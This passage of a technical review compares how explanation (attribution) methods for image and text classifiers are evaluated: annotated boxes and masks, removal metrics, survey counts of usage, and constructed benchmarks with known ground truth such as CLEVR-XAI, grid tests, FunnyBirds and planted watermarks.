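Petsiuk and colleagues said they used only automatic metrics on ImageNet because it lacks location annotations, but this is true only of the classification task. The localisation task uses the same 50,000 validation images, and since 2012 all of them have had a box around each object of the labelled category, 64,058 boxes in total. Workers also drew boxes on 523,966 of the 1.28 million training images.

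ImageNet had no masks, as Petsiuk and colleagues say, and its bounding boxes could not have been used to score every map they tested. They explained the network's top prediction, but the boxes surround only objects of the labelled category. They could still have scored the maps for correctly classified images, or explained the labelled class, as Zhang and colleagues did when they used these boxes in 2016. So annotation cost can't explain why researchers use removal metrics on ImageNet, because others had paid for the boxes years earlier.

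Annotations of chest X-rays are much scarcer. For *ChestX-ray8* (2017), the original version of ChestX-ray14, a radiologist drew boxes on only 983 of 108,948 images. The selection was meant to provide 200 examples of each of eight diseases. According to Stanford AIMI, which distributes the CheXlocalize masks, they cover only the validation and test images of CheXpert, a larger collection.

This scarcity is a bigger problem for training than for testing. *MedicalPatchNet* trained its network on 223,414 CheXpert images that had only software-assigned class labels, then compared the network's maps with the CheXlocalize masks using the hit rate and mean IoU. A few hundred masks can be enough to compare attribution methods, but they would be far too few to train such a network.

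### Images with nothing to outline

Some images are hard to annotate because they contain nothing definite to mark. ImageNet's organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories for the localisation task, partly to remove ones that were hard to localise, such as "New Zealand beach". A box around a beach would cover most of the photograph, so nearly every map would get a high energy score.

The SUN scene dataset contains outlines of thousands of walls, windows and chairs, but the outlines don't show which of these make a room a kitchen. An annotator could mark what seems to be the evidence, but this would be a rationale, and annotators disagree about rationales.

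Medical labels can also describe an absence. One of CheXpert's 14 labels, "No Finding", means that the X-ray shows no disease. A radiologist reaches that conclusion from the whole image and has nothing to outline. A network may still rely on one part of the image, such as the lower edge of the lungs, and a removal test can check whether it does.

When a model wrongly predicts an object that isn't in the photograph, annotators can't mark it. Removal metrics still work in this and similar cases, so a bigger annotation budget would not eliminate their advantage. Because these metrics need no annotations, Samek and colleagues could also run the same test on ImageNet's objects and on two collections of scenes.

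### What papers used up to 2020

The most useful evidence on actual use comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They reviewed 361 papers on explainable AI published between 2014 and 2020 at twelve major computer science conferences. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method, and the rest applied or evaluated existing ones. For each type of automatic evaluation, the review lists the papers that used it. Counting each paper once per row gives these totals:

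| Evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with an expected explanation | 62 |
| Any removal test | 55 |
| Removal or restoration in steps | 31 |
| Keeping only what the explanation marks | 16 |
| Removal of one feature at a time | 10 |
| Removal of everything the explanation marks | 6 |
| Both a comparison and a removal test | 13 |

The counts for the four specific kinds of removal add up to 63 because some papers used more than one kind. AOPC, deletion and insertion all count as removal or restoration in steps. An expected explanation is one that people consider right based on what they know about the subject, such as a box around the object or a marked rationale.

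Comparison was twice as common as removal in steps and slightly more common than all removal tests together, so these figures don't support the idea that removal was the dominant approach. The lead over all removal tests is uncertain, because the comparisons also include written explanations and prototypes, which are typical examples of a class. If only eight of the 62 papers compared only these other kinds of explanation, removal could be ahead for attribution maps. It is safest to conclude that the two approaches were about equally common.

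The counts also end only two years after Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion, so they could easily miss a later rise. They cover only major conferences, where medical imaging papers are probably less common than in specialist journals.

Neither approach was standard practice in those years. A third of the 312 papers that introduced a method supported it only with examples, such as a few heatmaps that looked sensible. Of the papers that introduced a method and evaluated it quantitatively, 73 measured only one property of the explanations, often coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or believe.

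### New tests proposed since then

In the more recent VXAI survey, the lead of annotation-based evaluation seems at first even clearer. Dembinsky and colleagues sort evaluation methods into 41 groups, of which comparison with ground-truth datasets has the most references, at 119. Guided perturbation, which alters the input in the order given by the explanation, has 75.

The count is a poor measure of popularity. It covers papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and Dembinsky and colleagues say they were not measuring reuse. A hundred papers that ran the deletion metric unchanged would add nothing to the 75, but a paper that compares explanations with a new set of annotations can count as a new variant. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the possible variants of this strategy as virtually unlimited.

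The group also mixes human annotations with synthetic datasets, whose makers know the right explanation because they designed the data. DFKI's online catalogue lists the two separately, with 69 references for human annotations and 50 for synthetic data. Human annotations alone therefore have fewer references than guided perturbation. Fifteen of the 69 compare written explanations with reference texts, and the other 54 are closer to comparisons with boxes, masks and rationales.

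The catalogue lists 50 papers with human annotations and 27 with synthetic data published up to 2020, compared with 19 and 23 from 2021 onwards. Both numbers may have fallen partly because the survey followed references backwards from earlier reviews, which would tend to miss recent papers. That would affect both lists, however, so the shift towards synthetic data is probably real. The shift doesn't show why researchers avoid human annotations, because synthetic data both saves annotators' time and can test faithfulness, which human annotations cannot do on their own.

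### Other reasons to use removal

Several prominent examples suggest that annotation costs are not the main reason researchers use removal metrics. If they were, researchers would use these metrics mostly where annotations are missing or expensive. But Poppi and colleagues ran average drop, deletion and insertion on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, every one of which has a bounding box. Localisation scores also remain common in medicine, where annotations cost the most. *MedicalPatchNet* and Qiu's study both used radiologists' marks, no doubt partly because doctors want to know where the disease is.

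Petsiuk and colleagues give the effort of human evaluation as one reason for proposing deletion and insertion, and say that automatic metrics save time and resources. But they put more weight on their argument that localisation scores don't test what the model used. They also call their metrics objective, meaning free from human bias. These objections would still apply even if annotations were free for every photograph.

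Nauta and colleagues collect reasons to evaluate explanations automatically rather than through user studies, in which people judge or work with explanations. These reasons include lower cost, easier replication and concern about poorly paid crowd workers. Critics of user studies also worry that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations. A localisation score computed from existing boxes also avoids a user study, so the savings are no reason to choose removal metrics over localisation scores. The worry about expectations applies to localisation scores too, because annotations record what people expect.

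Convenience probably matters too. Petsiuk and colleagues give the whole deletion procedure in about ten lines of pseudocode, and it treats the model as a black box, so the same program can test almost any classifier. Ready-made software is less of an advantage, because it covers both kinds of metric. One review in Dembinsky and colleagues' overview found 86 metrics in 17 software toolkits, and Quantus, one of the best-known toolkits, includes both faithfulness and localisation metrics. Users have to supply a mask for the localisation functions, whereas the faithfulness metrics work on any dataset because they need no annotations.

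Researchers also repeat earlier tests to compare results, which can favour either kind of metric. Petsiuk and colleagues used the Pointing Game, which needs annotations, so that they could compare their results with published ones, even though they had just argued against relying on it. They chose their versions of VOC and COCO, and the networks to go with them, for the same reason. Since then, the popularity of RISE has given authors a similar reason to report deletion and insertion, although the numbers are often hard to compare because papers use different replacement values.

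Neither survey asked authors why they chose their metrics, so it is uncertain how much each of these reasons matters. Researchers seem to be able to use removal metrics on scenes, wrong predictions and datasets without masks because these metrics need no annotations. This is a weaker reason for using them on ImageNet or COCO, where the annotations are free to download. There, the claim that they measure faithfulness probably matters more, along with habit and ease of use.

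### Masks from a click or a box

Annotation costs are also falling. In promptable segmentation, a person clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and a model returns a mask. The best-known such models are Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) and its successors. Making masks from a few clicks is an older idea. In 2017, Papadopoulos and colleagues passed their four extreme points to GrabCut, an established segmentation algorithm. The resulting masks overlapped the true objects 2 to 4 percentage points better than masks GrabCut made from a box alone.

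*Reducing manual workload in CT and MRI annotation* tested SAM 2 on medical scans. An annotator draws a single box at the centre of an object, SAM 2 outlines the object in all the slices, and the annotator reviews and corrects the masks. In the simulation, 30% of the masks for thigh bones in MRI scans and 53% of those for liver tumours in CT scans needed no correction. The paper uses these percentages to measure the reduction in workload. They don't translate directly into time saved, because the annotator still has to look at every mask and correction times can vary.

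Segmentation models trained on the assisted masks did about as well as models trained on the reference masks. The median Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, was 98.5% with assisted masks and 98.7% with reference masks for the thigh bones, and 77.3% and 77.0% for the tumours. These results support using assisted masks that an expert has corrected. Concluding that uncorrected masks are good enough would be risky, especially for tumours, where nearly half needed changes.

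Cheaper masks would remove some of the practical problems with localisation scores. Researchers could replace a loose box with an outline of the object, and small groups could annotate their own test images instead of relying on the same few datasets. If each scan took less expert time, they could also have several radiologists mark it, which would show how much a score depends on the annotator.

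The score would still measure agreement with a location, so the faithful map of the X-ray cross would score badly even against a perfect outline of the tumour. If a model outlines whatever the user points to, someone still has to decide what the mask should contain, such as whether the swelling around a glioma counts as part of the evidence. Even a model that found every car in a dataset without help would not show whether the classifier had used the cars.

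Promptable segmentation may be more useful for deciding what to remove. A researcher could click on the road in the six-region photograph to get a mask of it, then remove that region and measure the effect on the "car" score, although the choice of replacement would matter as much as before. Masks would also give more detail about context. Bach and colleagues could use the PASCAL VOC boxes to calculate how much relevance lay outside the boat, but not to separate the water from the sky or the shore. With a mask for each of these, they could have measured the water's share of the relevance and then removed the water to see whether the classifier depended on it.

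## Ground truth built into the data or the model

Map B of the six-region photograph is certainly the faithful one, because the model's formula is known. A trained network has no readable formula, but researchers can still set up a test so that they know part of the correct explanation. For example, they can put the evidence in a known place, or train the network on data that it cannot classify without a particular cue. In its catalogue, DFKI counts a comparison with such constructed ground truth as a test of faithfulness if the data allow only one correct explanation, which it notes is not always the case.

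### Evidence in a known place

CLEVR-XAI, for which Arras and colleagues devised relevance mass accuracy and rank accuracy, consists of computer-rendered scenes and questions about them. Each of the 10,000 scenes shows 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a grey surface. A typical question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The rendering software places the sphere, so it can produce an exact mask without an annotator. There are 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve comparing or counting objects. The correct map for a scene depends on the question, so a method that always highlights everything in the picture will score badly.

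The network under test correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones. Arras and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on the questions the network got right. The table shows the mean relevance mass accuracy of six of these methods on the simple questions. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network.

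| Method | Target object | All objects | Target object, large targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on this benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when its baseline was the average colour of the training images, which is close to the grey of the background, but only 0.27 with the all-black baseline that its inventors recommend for images.

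For complex questions, someone still has to decide which objects count as evidence. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the mask could contain only the cube or also the objects to be counted. Arras and colleagues made several masks for each question. With the narrowest, LRP scores 0.82 and integrated gradients 0.67. With the widest mask that still depends on the question, the gap narrows, with scores of 0.91 and 0.87.

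Ordinary photographs can provide a known location too, if the researcher arranges them in a grid. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe a test of this kind that Böhle and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The researcher puts four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, asks for a map of one class, and computes

grid score = positive attribution in that class's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

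This is the energy score with the cell as the annotation. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. The test needs only class labels, so it works on datasets without bounding boxes. Rao and colleagues used photographs that the network had individually classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell would probably contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

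They also found that an unfair comparison can produce differences between methods. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the final part of the network, while gradient methods usually explain all of it. The gradient methods' maps barely followed the cells of the grid when computed at the input, but integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when both were applied at the last layer.

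The equivalent in language is a hybrid document. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) joined random fragments of newsgroup posts or of Yelp reviews and had a classifier label the result. If the classifier predicts "Middle East politics", the attribution method scores a hit when its top-ranked word comes from a post on that topic. Checking this requires only the labels of the original posts. Poerner and colleagues assume that the most relevant word lies in a matching fragment only on average, because a word from another fragment may sometimes be the strongest evidence.

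They explain why they prefer this to marked text with "Kolstad", a surname that occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier has probably learned to associate the name with electronics. The LRP map of one post highlights the name, but the human annotator of that post did not mark it.

In their second test, a network reads a phrase such as "the link provided by the editor above" and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. An explanation method scores a hit if its top-ranked word is the subject, "link", which a parser can find automatically. LIMSSE, their own version of LIME for text, did best on the hybrid document test, while LRP and a related method called DeepLIFT were the most consistent across the two tests.

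### When several rules fit the data

In the grammar example, "editor" is singular too. A network that relied only on the nearest noun would still predict the right verb form, and a correct map of that network would highlight "editor". The sentence "the children with the telescope are home" is more informative, because a network relying on "telescope" would predict "is". Poerner and colleagues account for this problem with a second, looser score that accepts any noun of the predicted number.

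High accuracy doesn't show which rule a network learned if several rules give the same answers. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, which used photographs of dogs or birds on backgrounds that always matched the animal. The network was accurate on backgrounds alone, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a correct attribution map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. The benchmark would therefore mark a map that highlighted the dog as wrong, even though it could be right.

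Arras and colleagues tested the assumption on their own data. They argue that an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself, whereas a question about its shape might be answered partly from its shadow, which the masks leave out. If the network used evidence outside the masks for other questions, the scores should be clearly higher when only colour questions are counted. They hardly changed, with LRP rising from 0.85 to 0.87 and integrated gradients falling from 0.71 to 0.70.

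This is reassuring but somewhat circular, because it uses the maps under test to find out what the network used. Integrated gradients also puts 97% of its total on objects but only 71% on the target, which leaves 26% on objects that the question wasn't about. The map may be wrong, or the network may have used those objects, for instance to decide which sphere counts as "tiny". Removing or recolouring the other objects and asking the question again would help to show which explanation is right.

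Context can also affect a network's scores because of its architecture. Each value in a convolutional network depends on an area of the image called its receptive field, which is large in deep layers. In the grid test, the network processes all four photographs together and then pools its evidence for each class, so any cell can affect any score. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network recognises each dog correctly when shown it alone, but in the grid the second dog affects the score for the first dog's breed. A map that highlights both dogs therefore loses points even though it is faithful to the network.

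### Ruling out the alternatives

Rao and colleagues solve the problem by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores. The other photographs can't affect that head's score, so any attribution to them must be wrong. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners of the grid. A method that highlights a class wherever it appears, whether or not the network used it, will highlight both.

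Grad-CAM did this, and so scored worse on DiFull than on the ordinary grid. It averages its gradients over the whole picture, which mixes the two photographs. Gradient methods scored nearly perfectly on DiFull, even those that had done badly on the ordinary grid at the input layer. They cannot fail this test, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero by definition. A map of pure noise would also score 1 if the noise stayed inside the right cell, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't assess a map within a cell.

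DiFull runs a network in an artificial way, so Rao and colleagues add a milder test, DiPart, which keeps the separate heads but lets the photographs share the convolutional layers. Some information can then leak between neighbouring cells through the receptive fields. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, an extended 2023 version of the study, describes this as partial control over what the network can use.

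Zhou and colleagues take photographs of two similar bird species and relabel each photograph by coin toss, so the birds carry no information about the labels. They then alter every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others unchanged. A network that ignores the watermark would be right only half the time on average. Its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images is less than 1 in 10^43, so accuracy that high proves that the network used the watermark.

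They trained 100 networks this way with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map should put nearly all of its attribution on the region that the alteration affects. This also applies to unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is evidence for the negative label. None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best, with 69% of its attribution in these regions. An even map would have put 40% there, because the regions covered 40% of the image on average.

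For some alterations, an expected score of 100% may be too strict. Suppose the network has to detect whether a patch of the photograph has been brightened. A patch of medium brightness could be an unchanged part of a bright scene or a brightened part of a dim one, and the network can use the surrounding pixels to distinguish the two. Those pixels contain no information about the label by themselves, but because they help in classifying the patch, a faithful map might well give them some credit. A watermark is a cleaner test because it is recognisable without its surroundings.

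Zhou and colleagues also varied how much the birds revealed. If each label stays correct with probability r, where r is at least 0.5, a network that uses only the birds can't expect an accuracy above r. For r = 0.8, adding the watermark to no other evidence raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it to the birds raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1. The Shapley value averages the two gains, which gives the watermark at least 0.35 of the total gain of 0.5, or 70% of the credit. For a perfect classifier the general rule is

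watermark's share of the credit ≥ 1.5 − r

Many of the maps gave the altered region less than this. Even SHAP showed the expected decline with r only for watermarks.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the network's attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3% over eleven training runs.

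This is strong evidence against treating attention weights as attributions in such a network. Context may again be the reason, because the network combines each word with its neighbours before it computes attention. The weight on "beer" can therefore pass on information about the "the" in front of it.

Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better, selecting almost only articles. However, when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, the models also selected some from the other half, where articles carried no information about the label.

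### Removing parts without leaving a hole

Constructed data can also make removal tests more reliable, because the researcher knows what was behind each part of the image. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects cut out of COCO photographs onto photographs of scenes, producing 100,000 images from ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. Removing a pasted dog restores the original photograph instead of leaving a grey patch.

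They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then used removal to check what each relied on.

| Images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of about 10% is chance level. The same dog clearly matters more to the object network than to the scene network, so a good attribution method should give it more credit in the object network. Yang and Kim score a method by the difference in credit between the two networks, without claiming to know how much the dog deserves. This also prevents a method from scoring well by giving the dog a low value everywhere.

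In a finer version, they trained ten scene networks, varying the number of scene classes that contained dogs from one to ten. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every class, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed these drops closely. Guided backpropagation hardly changed and showed the dog's outline every time.

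Zhou and colleagues object that a network could recognise the bamboo forest from the scene alone and ignore the dog, even if the two always occur together. That is possible, but the drop from 97% to 78% shows that Yang and Kim's network did use the dog. Measuring reliance on the actual network is a good way to answer this kind of objection.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) goes further by including birds with missing parts among its 50,000 training images. It defines 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and its software can render any bird without its beak. If a beakless bird fits two species, the network learns to give each the same probability. A beakless bird in the test is therefore in-distribution, and the network has learned to treat the missing beak as missing information. Madsen and colleagues later sought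 the same property in language models trained on masked words.

The central test removes one part at a time and records how far the score for the correct species falls. Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution on each part and compare the two rankings:

single deletion score = (1 + average rank correlation) / 2

Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and an unrelated ranking gives about 0.5. The test solves the problem of strange inputs but not the problem of redundant evidence. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually.

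Another of their tests relies on the design alone. Each species is a known combination of parts, so the researcher can list every set of parts that is enough to identify it. Suppose a species can be identified by its tail and wings together, or by its beak and feet together. An explanation that names the beak and feet gets full marks, and one that names the beak and tail gets half. But a network could be just as accurate using the tail and wings, and an explanation of that network that named the beak and feet would be wrong and still get full marks. The removal tests can catch this mistake because they depend on what the network does.

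Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. All were weak on single deletion. Many methods could find the important parts but did not rank them reliably. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, got the highest overall score. An attribution map implicitly describes an additive model, and BagNet is close to one, so part of its lead may come from being easier to explain.

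### Models with a known formula

With a simple enough model, such as the six-region one, the researcher can read the answer directly from the formula. Even then it isn't always obvious what the correct explanation is. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, criticise benchmarks for tabular data that use the coefficients of a linear model as the correct explanation of every prediction. Take the model

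score = 0.7 × x₁ + 0.3 × x₂

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the first term contributes 0.7 and the second contributes 3, relative to a baseline of zero. The second input matters more for this prediction, but a benchmark that uses the coefficients would penalise a map for ranking it first. The six-region model avoids this problem because every visible region has the value 1, so each contribution equals its coefficient.

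Rawal and colleagues also object to metrics that compare only the order or the signs of the attributions. Such metrics do not distinguish a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with 0.99 and 0.98, although x₂ is almost irrelevant in the first model and nearly as important as x₁ in the second. Comparing the actual contributions would address both objections, but the researcher would still have to choose a baseline.

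The AXE metric needs neither ground truth nor altered inputs. It measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output across real data. This avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs, but it seems to reward explanations for choosing features that merely accompany the ones the model used. If nearly every car in a dataset stands on a road, the car body will predict the model's output well even if the model uses only the road.

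Researchers can also use known answers to test the metrics themselves, as Domeniconi and colleagues did with artificial images.

### Whether the rankings carry over

Constructed benchmarks sometimes contradict other tests. On CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were among the better methods. An experiment that used remove and retrain (ROAR) on natural photographs found both to be at best about as good as a random ranking. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference to ROAR's retraining, to which Nielsen and colleagues also objected. But the two tests also used different networks, images and settings, and integrated gradients would have done poorly on CLEVR-XAI too if it had used its usual black baseline.

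CLEVR-XAI also reverses the result of a test with randomised weights, similar to the one that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used. Grad-CAM passed that test, but guided backpropagation failed it, which is a serious failure. On CLEVR-XAI, however, guided backpropagation put 58% of its total attribution on the target object and 72% on all objects together, so about four fifths of the attribution on objects was on the right one. A simple outline detector could not achieve this, so the maps must have depended on the question to some extent.

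Two constructed benchmarks can also rank methods differently. Grad-CAM was the worst method on CLEVR-XAI and one of the best in Yang and Kim's tests, where guided backpropagation did badly. Object size probably explains part of the difference. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and many CLEVR-XAI targets are small. For large targets, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, about the same as the plain gradient's. Yang and Kim scaled their objects to between a third and a half of the scene, which suits a coarse map much better. They also measured how a map changes from one network to another, which doesn't require a sharp outline.

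Yang and Kim argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. They don't claim that a method which does well on their data will also do well on natural images. Their argument makes sense if the constructed task is easier in every way that matters to the method. A scene with small objects on a plain background is simpler than a natural image but harder for Grad-CAM, so failing on it is weak evidence that Grad-CAM will fail on images in which the object fills half the frame.

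The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of images. On FunnyBirds, whether RISE or the product of gradient and input ranked higher depended on the network, although the images were the same. Rao and colleagues found that blurring the maps from the product of gradient and input greatly improved its grid scores on VGG11, but not on ResNet18. They traced the difference to batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network. When they added it to VGG11, the improvement disappeared. A ranking that depends on one such step is unlikely to hold for every network trained on natural photographs.

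When Hesse and colleagues added real backgrounds and textured parts to FunnyBirds, their results stayed largely the same because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is some evidence that the findings don't depend on plain graphics, but natural images also contain useful cues that nobody planned. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that before using an attribution method to examine a real model, a developer should train a similar model that is guaranteed to rely on a known cue, then check whether the method finds it. A hospital could add a small mark to its own X-rays, shuffle the labels as in the bird experiment, and train the same kind of network it plans to use. Because the images and architecture would be close to the real ones, the result should carry over to the real model better than a ranking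 from rendered shapes. If the method missed the planted mark, the hospital would have little reason to trust it to find an accidental one. Finding the mark would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, because an accidental cue may be much harder to see.
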